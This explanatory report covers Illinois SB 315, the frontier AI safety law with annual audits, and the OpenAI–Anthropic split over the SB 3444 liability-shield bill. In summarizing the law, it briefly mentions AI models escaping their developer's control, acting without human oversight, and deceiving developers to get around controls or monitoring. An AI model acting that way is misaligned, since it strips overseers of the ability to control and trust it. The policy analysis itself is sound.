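# OpenAI and Anthropic's endorsements of Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act

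## What the Illinois law requires and how it passed

The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act is an Illinois law on the safety of the most capable AI models. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, after the legislature passed it as Senate Bill 315 (SB 315). It is the first US state law to make the largest AI developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their safety practices. OpenAI and Anthropic, which will both have to pay for these audits, testified in favor of the bill.

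OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes a rival chatbot, Claude. The two companies do not usually lobby together, and in the same legislative session they took opposite sides on a separate Illinois bill on AI liability.

Illinois was the third state to pass a law of this kind, after California and New York. The three laws share their main thresholds and definitions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's comparison, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois's largest addition is the yearly audit.

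### Which companies and which risks the law covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers of frontier models. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including later rounds of training such as fine-tuning. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that learned from a broad data set and can adapt to many kinds of task.

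Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those whose gross revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A bank with billions in revenue that only uses someone else's model is therefore outside the Act, and a start-up that trains a frontier model but has little revenue has only the lighter duties.

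The law deals with catastrophic risk, and the definition is narrow. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. (The figure of $1 million in Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, is a slip.) The incident must also come about in one of three ways:

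- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model escapes the control of its developer or user.

Even then, the law does not cover risks from information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, or harm to which the developer's model made no material contribution. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The law also excludes harm that reaches users one at a time, such as harm from a chatbot's bad mental health advice, though other bills in the same legislative package dealt with some of it.

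### What the companies must do

The central document is the "frontier AI framework", in which a large frontier developer describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards the developer applies when a model reaches them, the security of unreleased models against theft, and the risks from models used only internally. The developer must publish the framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification.

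The list sets the topics a framework must cover, but the company decides what to say about each one. The Act does not set a level of danger at which a developer must hold back a model. The framework is legally binding because the Act requires the company to follow it, and the state can fine a company that doesn't.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output supported, the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company that already includes all this in a system card, the technical document that developers often publish with a new model, does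 not need a separate report. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

Models can also pose risks before anyone outside the company uses them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large frontier developers must therefore send the state emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

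The rules on "critical safety incidents" cover all frontier developers. A developer must report an incident to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. When an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, the developer has only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. The public can also report incidents.

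Most of the incidents that developers must report under the law involve harm that has already happened. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers set in training that in effect are the model, only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to loss of control over a model. Another kind of incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Incident reports are exempt from the state's Freedom of Information Act. From 2029, the agency will send the governor and the legislature a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about them.

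The whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them, or use a contract to silence them, when they have reasonable cause to report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with officers and directors each quarter, except that an officer accused in a report may not see it. For employees in other jobs, the legislature amended the state's general Whistleblower Act to bar employers from punishing anyone who discloses a violation of the AI law in good faith.

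A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's name, its offices in the state, its main owners and its contacts. The developers also pay fees to share the agency's costs of running the scheme.

Finally, each large frontier developer must have an independent third party audit its compliance with its framework and the related disclosure rules every year. The developer then publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

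### Enforcement and penalties

Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. They apply when a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a required document, skips the audit, does not report an incident, does not follow its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The maximum first penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for larger companies.

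Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the penalty clause names only large frontier developers. A separate penalty of $1,000 a day applies for operating without a disclosure statement or failing to correct false information in one.

The Act gives private citizens no new right to sue, and it leaves existing rights and remedies under other laws unchanged. It contains no liability shield, a provision that would protect developers from lawsuits over certain harms if they met set conditions.

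### When the duties begin

Under Section 99, the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and only two of the companies' duties, the safety framework and the audit, start later. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) also describes two stages, with most provisions in the first. Some published accounts differ from the statute. Dougherty says the whole law takes effect on January 1, 2028, and one passage in Davis Wright Tremaine's comparison also puts the transparency and incident reports in 2028.

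| Duty | Who has it | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency reports | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | January 1, 2027 |
| Incident reports | All frontier developers | January 1, 2027 |
| Whistleblower protections | All frontier developers; large ones add an anonymous channel | January 1, 2027 |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | January 1, 2027 |
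| Disclosure statement and fees | Large frontier developers | January 1, 2027 |
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | January 1, 2028 |
| Annual audit | Large frontier developers | January 1, 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying, if later |

Because the law's requirements take effect in stages, a large developer's transparency reports during 2027 must summarize the risk assessments it made under its safety framework, although Illinois will not yet require it to have a framework. This probably matters little in practice. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a guide for developers, advises them to start from the frameworks they have prepared for California or New York.

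### Local and federal law

The Act reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, so Chicago, for instance, cannot write its own rules for them. Lawyers call this preemption, a term that also covers federal law displacing state law.

Throughout the spring, it was unclear whether federal law would displace the Illinois law. President Donald Trump had issued an order discouraging states from regulating AI, but Congress had not passed a national law. Pluribus News' *Blue states push toward de facto national AI safety standard* (2026) describes the final vote in Illinois as defiance of a Trump administration warning to wait for a national framework.

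Many in the industry also wanted states to wait. The Daily Herald's *Illinois Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate AI* reports their standard complaint, that state laws create a "patchwork" of differing rules that makes it hard to do business. The sponsors responded by closely copying California's and New York's laws. Legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, enough for matching laws to work as a national standard.

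Lawyers disagree on whether this succeeded. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as one more piece of "an emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine sees effectively a national standard, but warns that companies still have to plan for differences in audits, whistleblower rules and administering agencies. The second reading fits the definitions and thresholds better, since these are nearly identical, but the audit requirements differ.

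The state agency can also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is strict enough, and developers can then comply with the Act by following the federal rules. California and New York have similar provisions, but Morrison Foerster points out that Illinois requires the federal regime to include independent audits. A federal rule that required only disclosure would therefore not exempt developers from the Illinois audit unless Congress also preempted the state law.

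### How the bill passed

State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, first filed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on February 3, 2026, as SB 3312. The synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) lists a safety framework, incident reports, penalties and a plan for a public cloud computing service called ILCompute, but no audits. The official history in the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026) shows that the bill gained co-sponsors during April and May but never left committee.

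Edly-Allen moved the proposal from SB 3312 to SB 315, a bill from January 2025 titled "BUSINESS-TECH". According to the action history in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a Senate committee had approved SB 315 11-0 in March 2025, but the bill then stalled one step short of a floor vote. On May 11, 2026, Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced its entire text with the AI law. About two weeks of the session remained once the new bill was public, so switching bills probably saved much-needed time.

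Illinois Senate Democrats presented a package of eight AI bills, including SB 315, at a press conference on May 13. Senator Bill Cunningham said the package was partly a response to the lack of federal action. The Senate Executive Committee backed the new text of SB 315 13-0 the same day, though the Republican leader, John Curran, objected that it placed few limits on who could serve as an auditor.

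The bill was rewritten over the following week, based on recommendations and requests from the state emergency management agency, Senate Republicans, Anthropic, and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). Schweikert does not say who requested which change, so this account doesn't establish whether Anthropic asked for the later deadlines, for example.

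The first draft, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of May 11, had audits starting on January 1, 2027, and gave no later date for the safety framework. The May 19 rewrite, also published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), moved both to 2028. It also set standards for auditors' competence and independence, created the disclosure statements, and required any federal substitute to include audits. Some of these changes eased the burden on developers and others added to it, roughly as one would expect from that mix of requests.

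Under the May 19 text, an unaffiliated person who modified a frontier model would have been responsible for the modified version if they met the definition of a frontier developer, and the original developer would not. The enacted law has no such language, so one of the last two amendments, filed on May 20 and 21, must have removed it. That leaves less guidance on modified versions of openly available models, which some of the bill's opponents were worried about.

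The Executive Committee approved the rewrite 13-0 on May 20, and Sue Rezin, a Republican senator, became a chief co-sponsor that day. The full Senate adopted all four amendments and passed the bill 52-5 on May 21, with only Republicans voting against it. Some accounts give May 22, but the bill's action history lists May 21, and according to a release from the Illinois Senate Democrats, the package passed on a Thursday, which was the 21st.

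The only divided House vote was procedural, a 66-29 vote on May 25 to suspend a House rule. The House Executive Committee approved the bill 12-0 the next day, and the full House passed it 110-0 on May 27. Varona (2026) reported in *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* that Pritzker announced on social media the same day that he would sign it. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, had filed a motion to reconsider the vote, which held up the bill until he withdrew the motion on May 29.

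The legislature sent the bill to the governor on June 26. Pritzker signed it in Chicago on July 6, blaming Congress and the president for not passing something similar. Representatives of Anthropic attended the ceremony.

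## The Illinois liability bill that divided the two companies

About a month before OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, they took opposite sides on another Illinois bill. SB 3444 would have protected AI developers from lawsuits over the largest disasters their models might help cause. OpenAI supported it in April 2026 and Anthropic opposed it. In May, OpenAI disowned the bill's central provision.

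Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, on February 4, 2026. He later helped present the package that included SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Pritzker signed. The two bills had similar names but did very different things.

### How the shield worked

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) is about six pages long and mainly creates a safe harbor, the legal term for a shield from liability. A developer could not be held liable for "critical harms" from a frontier model if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had met certain safety and disclosure requirements. It had to publish a safety and security protocol, follow that protocol until the model's release, and publish a transparency report when the model came out.

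Any company that had trained a frontier model, or started to, could qualify for protection. The bill defined frontier models slightly more broadly than SB 315 did, using the same threshold of training operations but also including models whose computing cost more than $100 million. Quartz (2026) gives only the cost test, but meeting either test was enough. The bill had no revenue threshold and did not require developers to publish anything, so a broad definition only meant that more companies could be protected.

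The bill defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, brought about in one of two ways. Either the model caused or "materially enabled" the harm through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or it acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Quartz lists such weapons as a third kind of harm, but under the bill they counted only if the harm met one of those thresholds. The liability shield would therefore not have covered a weapon that killed ten people and did little damage.

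Oddly, this meant that a careless developer would have had more to fear from a lawsuit over 99 casualties than from one over 100. Some very large disasters also fell outside the shield. If a criminal used a model to hack a power grid and directed it at every step, the developer would have had no protection, even if the losses ran to billions of dollars, because the attack used none of the listed weapons and a person was in control.

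The protocol had to summarize seven topics, including the developer's tests for foreseeable critical harms, the thresholds at which it would judge a model dangerous, its safeguards, and "whether and how" it would use outside evaluators. A developer could apparently satisfy the requirement on evaluators by writing that it would not use any. SB 3444 would have given a company immunity for keeping the promises in its protocol, even if it had promised very little, whereas SB 315 punishes a company for breaking the promises in its own framework.

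There were several ways around even these conditions:

- A developer did not have to publish anything for a new model if it foresaw no material difference in abilities or risks from one it had already evaluated in a similar way.
- A developer with a similar protocol counted as compliant if it agreed to follow the European Union's safety requirements, or if it gave a US federal agency access to its models for testing. Read literally, this clause could have waived the condition about recklessness too, though that was probably loose drafting.
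- A developer also counted as compliant if it complied with another state's "substantially similar" framework. California and New York had already passed laws of this sort, so the largest developers could probably have had the shield without doing anything new in Illinois.

The whole Act would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

The bill set no penalties, even for the one thing it prohibited, a false or misleading certification about an agreement with a federal agency. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), an article in Fortune, describes the bill as requiring a public safety plan without any means of enforcement. Strictly speaking, the bill did not require a plan, since a developer that published nothing would only have lost the liability shield.

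### A careless developer, with and without the bill

Suppose a company trains a frontier model and publishes a protocol promising to test whether the model can help people make biological weapons. It runs the tests, but the testers ask only direct questions and miss that the model gives dangerous help when a user splits a request into parts that look harmless. Most competent developers would have caught this. After release, an attacker uses the model to make a weapon that kills 150 people.

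The company has been negligent, because it did not take the care a reasonable developer would have taken, but not reckless, which roughly means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway.

Without SB 3444, the families can sue the company for negligence, and perhaps for supplying a defective product. Legal Examiner lists both among the existing claims that may be open to people in Illinois harmed by AI. The families might well lose, since the company would argue that the attacker caused the deaths and that nobody could have foreseen this particular trick. But the quality of the tests would be a central question in the case, and the company would have a reason to settle.

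Under SB 3444, the quality of the tests hardly matters. Because the deaths are a critical harm and the company published its documents and followed its protocol, the families would have to prove recklessness, for instance with an internal message showing that a tester warned about split requests and a manager released the model anyway. That would only remove the bill's liability shield, and they would still have to prove an ordinary claim, as they would without the bill. If the attack had killed or seriously injured 90 people and done less than $1 billion in damage, the shield would not have applied, and proving carelessness could have been enough.

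The attacker would be liable in either case, but few attackers could compensate 150 families. In practice, the bill would have left most of the loss with the victims.

### Where the companies stood in April

According to Quartz, Wired first reported that OpenAI was backing the bill. PPC Land called this a notable shift, since the company had largely defended itself against restrictive bills until then. An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that the bill's approach would reduce "the risk of serious harm from the most advanced AI systems" while still letting people and businesses have the technology. In its comments to Fortune, OpenAI stressed transparency and pointed to its work with lawmakers in California and New York, whose laws it hoped would inform a national framework. None of these statements, as Munis reports them, mentions liability.

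Anthropic's statement was almost entirely about the liability protection. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state and local governments, told Fortune that the company opposed the bill and that transparency legislation should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". "All" is too strong, since developers would have stayed liable for recklessness and for any harm below the thresholds. But the phrase fairly describes what a careless developer would have received after a catastrophe. Anthropic also trains frontier models, so it was opposing protection it could have used itself.

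Anthropic supported a different bill, SB 3261. According to the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), the bill would have required frontier developers and large chatbot providers to write, publish and comply with a "public safety and child protection plan". The attorney general would have set up a system for the companies and the public to report safety incidents. Munis adds that the bill made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury (including self-harm) or severe emotional distress. In April, Anthropic was therefore backing a bill that added liability for harm to children, while OpenAI was backing one that removed liability for a different kind of harm.

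SB 315, the bill that became law, seems to draw on more than one earlier bill. According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, a newsletter article from May, it began as SB 3261. But its new text took its title and Senate sponsor from SB 3312, whose synopsis did not mention audits. The synopsis of the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705*, a House bill with the same title as SB 3261, did list third-party audits of large frontier developers. Daniel Didech sponsored HB4705 and later sponsored SB 315 in the House. The audits therefore probably came from HB4705 or SB 3261, but SB 315 left out the child protection plan.

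### What the lawyers objected to

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University who studies AI liability, told Fortune that "intentional or reckless" is not a common standard for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities. The law typically holds such companies strictly liable, meaning that their state of mind does not matter. A firm that uses explosives, for example, generally pays for the damage they do to others even if it took every precaution. Lior thought the bill set the bar "very low" because it would be very hard to prove that a company had done something intentionally when AI was involved.

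Lior's comparison depends on whether building a frontier model belongs in the same legal class as blasting, which is an open question. The objection doesn't depend on the comparison, because even ordinary negligence, the standard that applies to drivers and doctors, is stricter than the standard in SB 3444.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thought SB 3444 gave developers "near total protection from liability" in return for "a very weak requirement", and called the approach "pretty indefensible". Weil already had a firm view, having worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would put more liability on developers, but the text of SB 3444 supports both parts of the criticism. The largest developers already mostly met its conditions, and for the worst disasters it left only claims that a developer had acted intentionally or recklessly. Charlie Bullock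 of the legal research group LawAI called the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time", Transformer reports.

A defender of the bill could reply that recklessness is easier to prove than Lior's remark suggests, because AI companies record their tests. If a developer's protocol set a danger threshold, and its own results showed that a model had crossed it, releasing the model without further safeguards would look reckless. In that case, publishing the protocol would help victims prove recklessness.

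That reply works only when the company has found the problem. In the example above, the developer escapes liability because its testers did not find the flaw. Because the shield depended on what the company knew, a developer would have had a legal reason not to look too hard for flaws. A minimum standard for testing might have corrected this, but the bill set none. Under negligence law, by contrast, a company can be liable for what it should have found.

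Experts told Fortune in April that the bill was unlikely to pass.

### OpenAI's change of position

In mid-May, as the revised SB 315 came before the Illinois Senate, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer sent the senators written testimony, which Transformer obtained. OpenAI endorsed the bill, partly because it wanted the large states to have matching laws. Niedermeyer also wrote of the earlier bill that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444".

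The two bills that OpenAI had now supported were far apart:

| | SB 3444 | SB 315 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties that count as catastrophic | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Safety document | Optional; a condition of the shield | Mandatory for large frontier developers |
| Outside audit | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Lawsuits by victims | Barred for critical harms unless the developer was reckless or acted intentionally | Existing rights unchanged; no new right to sue |

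Niedermeyer did not present this as a change of mind. She said OpenAI had testified for SB 3444 because the bill would contribute to a coordinated approach to frontier safety and to "harmonization with emerging national standards". She said the company had been silent on the liability shield, and "some took it as an endorsement of a no liability framework".

Parts of this are supported by the evidence. The bill recognized European, federal and other states' rules and would have given way to a federal law, so the interest in harmonization has a basis in the text. OpenAI's April statements to the press are also consistent with silence about liability.

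SB 3444 contained almost nothing besides the liability shield. Publishing a protocol was a condition of the shield, and the recognition of other governments' rules mainly gave developers other ways to qualify for it. Without the shield, the bill would have affected only developers that filed a false certificate, so it is hard to see what supporting the bill but not the shield could have meant. Transformer also reports that the bill's sponsor had described it as "an initiative of OpenAI". If that is accurate, OpenAI did more than testify for someone else's proposal, and its silence on the shield is harder to explain as an oversight. However, the sponsor's description does not establish who drafted the shield or whether OpenAI asked for it.

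Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode and a frequent opponent of OpenAI in state legislatures, said in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, published on May 20, that OpenAI's work in the states had looked "extremely reactive and haphazard" until Illinois. To him, the endorsement of SB 315 looked more like a "deliberate reset", perhaps "after maybe realizing that some stuff was not working". Calvin was talking about OpenAI's state lobbying as a whole. He had expected the company to push for a bill without audits and was pleasantly surprised by the result. His account differs from the explanation that OpenAI was clearing up a misunderstanding. An OpenAI spokesperson came closer to Calvin's account when they told Transformer that getting legislation right was an iterative process.

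Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, suggested that OpenAI may have come to appreciate what is at stake, or that Chris Lehane, its head of public affairs, may have sensed how opinion was moving. The public evidence fits either motive. A pure misunderstanding is the least likely explanation, because OpenAI supported the whole bill and then rejected its main provision after a month of heavy criticism. Drafts of the bill, or OpenAI's correspondence with Cunningham's office, could show whether the company originally wanted the shield.

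OpenAI lost little by giving up the safe harbor, because SB 3444 had stalled by then. The official history in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the bill went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on May 22, the day after the Senate passed SB 315. Niedermeyer's sentence also rejected only the safe harbor in that bill, so OpenAI remained free to support a different one elsewhere.

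## Why Anthropic supported the law

Anthropic already supported regulating frontier developers before it endorsed SB 315. When it opposed SB 3444 in April 2026, it was backing SB 3261, which would have regulated those developers, and in early May it testified for the House version of SB 3261. Anthropic argues that AI models are becoming dangerous faster than Congress is acting, and that a company's own account of its safety work now needs an outside check. Its early statements mostly stressed disclosure, and outside checks became prominent only later.

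### What the company said in Illinois

James Hartmann, who handles Anthropic's state and local government affairs in the region, testified to committees for the company. Cesar Fernandez, who runs that work nationwide, gave its statements to the press.

Hartmann testified in the House on HB 4705, Daniel Didech's bill. According to The Center Square, a news service that covers state government, Hartmann said companies "at the very forefront" should work with states on "three reasonable things": disclosing their safety frameworks, disclosing what their safety assessments find, and reporting incidents to the authorities. Audits are not among the three, although Didech said independent auditing was one way his bill would break new ground. Hartmann may have said more than the news service reported, but the testimony suggests that Anthropic supported a bill with audits in it mainly for its other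 provisions.

On May 13, a few days after Anthropic testified for HB 4705, Hartmann told the Senate Executive Committee that the company also supported SB 315. *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) describes HB 4705 as the more stringent of the two bills, because it would also have required large AI companies to report safety incidents involving children and keep a child protection plan for chatbots that minors were likely to use. The Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, had carried a version of Didech's bill but said she switched to SB 315 because of "recommendations and red lines" that came up in negotiations. Moore does not say whose red lines they were.

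Fernandez gave the fullest statement on May 27, the day the House passed SB 315. Perlo (2026) quotes much of it in the NBC News article *Illinois Legislature passes historic AI bill that would require third-party safety audits*. Fernandez began with the audits, which no other state required. He then said the bill took "the safety practices leading labs already follow voluntarily" and helped turn them into a baseline for "every leading AI developer". His examples were publishing a safety framework, reporting transparently and protecting whistleblowers.

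Capitol News Illinois quoted another part of the statement, in which Fernandez said "enforceable accountability matters more than ever" as models grow more powerful. He added that Illinois had "set a new standard" and that Anthropic hoped other states and the federal government would build on it.

### Whether Anthropic was the first to support the bill

Anthropic says it was the first AI lab to support SB 315, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. The dates neither confirm nor refute this claim.

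SB 315 had nothing to do with AI safety until May 11, when Edly-Allen filed the new text. Hartmann testified for it two days later. (Moore dates the committee's vote to Thursday, May 14, but LegiScan and an Illinois Senate Democrats release both date it to Wednesday, May 13.) Moore quotes a statement of support that Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave that same Wednesday. If Anthropic publicly supported the bill before OpenAI did, it was by a few hours. Anthropic could also have promised its support privately before the text came out, since both companies had lobbyists in Springfield and took part in the negotiations.

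Anthropic has a better claim than OpenAI to have supported the policy first. Munis reported Anthropic's support for SB 3261 on April 17, when OpenAI was still backing the liability shield. By the time SB 315 came up in committee, Anthropic had also testified for Didech's Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act (HB 4705), which included audits, unlike OpenAI's bill at that point, SB 3444.

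### The argument in steps

Anthropic made its case in pieces, over almost a year and in more than one state. Put together, the pieces form an argument:

1. AI models are becoming dangerous faster than Congress is passing laws, so the states have to act.
2. Published safety plans and self-reporting are no longer enough.
3. Someone outside the company must therefore verify that it does what it says.
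4. Since the risks keep growing, each state can add to what the last one required.

Each step in the argument needs its own justification, because someone could accept the case for state action but reject audits, or accept audits but want states to go no further than that.

### Faster than Congress

When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, it said that advances in powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". When Illinois voted eight months later, Congress had still not passed a national law. A few days before the Illinois House vote, President Trump also pulled back from a much milder measure, deciding at the last minute not to sign an executive order that would have set up a voluntary safety testing framework. Two people familiar with the draft told NBC News that the order would have let government agencies vet advanced models before their public release.

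Anthropic would still prefer a federal law, according to Moore. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reports that in June the company asked Congress not to block state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal one. Didech took a similar position, telling NBC News that "the states shouldn't be doing this" but had no choice because Congress had not taken up the issue.

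The evidence that the danger is growing came largely from the companies themselves. According to Schweikert, Scott Wisor testified to the legislature that three leading companies had found in their own safety evaluations that their models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon. Wisor, policy director of Secure AI, the nonprofit that helped shape the bill, also said that AI models' capabilities double every four months.

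Schweikert's article doesn't say what Wisor was measuring, and "capabilities" have no single unit, so the figure is best treated as a rough indication of pace. The law's audits start in January 2028, about 19 months after the House vote, which is time for almost five doublings. On Wisor's figure, the first models audited would be more than 25 times as capable as the ones legislators were worrying about. The original draft would have started audits a year earlier. The delay has a practical justification, because no state has required this kind of audit before and auditors need time to learn how to do it. Even so, anyone persuaded by the argument from speed has reason to worry about the delay.

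### What Claude Mythos added

That spring, the best-known example of a dangerous model was Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company said was too powerful to release to the public. In his statement on the House vote, Fernandez remarked that models were growing more powerful, which brings Mythos to mind, although he did not name it.

Mythos made the risk less hypothetical for legislators, because its developer had just announced that it had built a model it should not release.

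It also showed how much everyone else depends on the developer. Anthropic tested the model, interpreted the results, decided to hold it back and told the public. A less careful company might have run weaker tests and never learned what its model could do, and another might have seen the same results and released the model anyway with a reassuring summary. Outsiders would struggle to tell either company from one whose model was safe.

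Ordinary disclosure works least well for a model that its developer withholds from release. SB 315 does not require a transparency report for such a model, which leaves the safety framework and the periodic summaries of risk from internal use, both written by the developer. An auditor could at least check whether the developer had tested and guarded the model as promised in its framework.

One company's voluntary restraint doesn't bind its competitors, or the same company a year later when it needs the revenue. So although Anthropic held Mythos back without a law requiring it, that doesn't show that voluntary restraint is enough. Anthropic had raised the risk of a company going back on its commitments in December 2025, when it published its plan for complying with California's law. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) quotes its view that under the law, companies' commitments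 to transparency "can't be abandoned quietly".

### Why self-reporting is not enough

In December, Anthropic valued the law because it stopped companies from dropping their promises. By the following summer, it wanted more. Politico reported on July 15, 2026, nine days after Pritzker signed SB 315, that Anthropic planned to pursue AI laws state by state and believed transparency and self-reporting were not "sufficient anymore". Ten months earlier, the company had endorsed a California law that relied on both and required no audit. Its position was that the models had since advanced beyond what that kind of law could handle, not that the endorsement had been a mistake.

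Wisor told WIRED that AI companies "grade their own homework". He identified a real gap, though the phrase is a little unfair to California's law, which also protects whistleblowers.

A developer could promise in its framework to test every new model for help with biological weapons before its own staff start using it, then fall behind schedule and give several hundred engineers access two weeks before the tests are finished. Even if the tests found no problem and the transparency report released with the model accurately described them and their results, the company would have broken its own safety rule. If the tests had gone badly, it would have found out only after engineers had been using the model for two weeks.

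Under a law based on disclosure, the state would probably learn of this only if an employee came forward. An auditor with access to the company's records could find it by comparing two dates. Under SB 315, the attorney general could then seek a penalty because the developer had not followed its framework, which is what Fernandez's "enforceable accountability" means in practice. California can also hold a company to its published framework, but that is hard to do when nobody outside the company can see whether it has complied.

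If the company in the example had never promised to test before internal use, the auditor would have had nothing to find. As the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains, the audits confirm that companies comply "with their own standards". The Illinois audit does not assess whether those standards are any good. The worry about self-reporting applies to the standards too, since a company that might misjudge its own compliance might just as easily misjudge how dangerous its model is. Anthropic's argument therefore supports going further than Illinois did, which helps explain why the company did not treat SB 315 as sufficient.

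### Adding a requirement at a time

Fernandez's hope that other states would "build on" the Illinois law fits how these laws had developed. California required published frameworks and incident reports, and New York followed with a similar law. New York's legislature had first passed an audit requirement similar to Illinois's, according to the NYU center, but the state's final law omits it. Illinois then adopted largely the same disclosure rules and added the audit, which the law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), calls "a significant new obligation".

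There is a good reason to proceed this way, though Fernandez did not state it. A frontier developer does not train a separate model for each state, and it would make little sense to keep a separate safety framework for each. When an auditor checks the company for Illinois, people in Ohio and Texas get most of the benefit, so one state is enough to introduce a requirement for the whole country. An identical audit law in Massachusetts would add a second enforcer and some protection against Illinois repealing its version, but developers would hardly change what they do, so a state that wants to reduce the risk further has to require something new.

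Small steps are also easier to pass. SB 315 passed the House 110-0, partly because its sponsors could say that most of it was already law in two large states. Didech told WIRED that laws like this one make federal legislation more likely. A requirement that companies already follow is easier to defend in Congress than an untried one.

The drawback is that if every state adds something, the laws stop matching, and the industry's complaint about a patchwork becomes more accurate with each new law. How much this matters depends on what the states add. A company can comply with several laws at once by following the strictest, as long as the extra duties add to one another without conflicting. It has a real problem if one state accepts an auditor that another disqualifies, or if two states require incompatible things in the same document. The Illinois audit creates no such conflict so far, because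 no other state has an audit rule.

Jonathan Iwry, who works on AI accountability at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, had the opposite worry. In comments that Schweikert quotes, he called many of the bill's requirements modest for the technology involved, and asked whether such laws would become a "springboard" to stronger rules or modest standards would "get locked in as the long-term norm". Anthropic's plan addresses Iwry's concern only if some state adopts stronger rules. The main test of whether one will is a Massachusetts bill, on which Anthropic and OpenAI disagree.

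### Voluntary practices and a new standard

Fernandez said on the same day that SB 315 put into law what leading labs already did and that it set a new standard. WAND, an Illinois television station, ran the two remarks one after the other. They seem to conflict, since a law that only requires what companies already do would not be much of a new standard.

The remarks are best read as being about different parts of the law. The voluntary practices Fernandez listed were safety frameworks, transparent reporting and whistleblower protection. He did not say that leading labs already paid for annual independent compliance audits, which no other state requires. On this reading, the statement is consistent, because Illinois took three familiar practices and added a way to check them.

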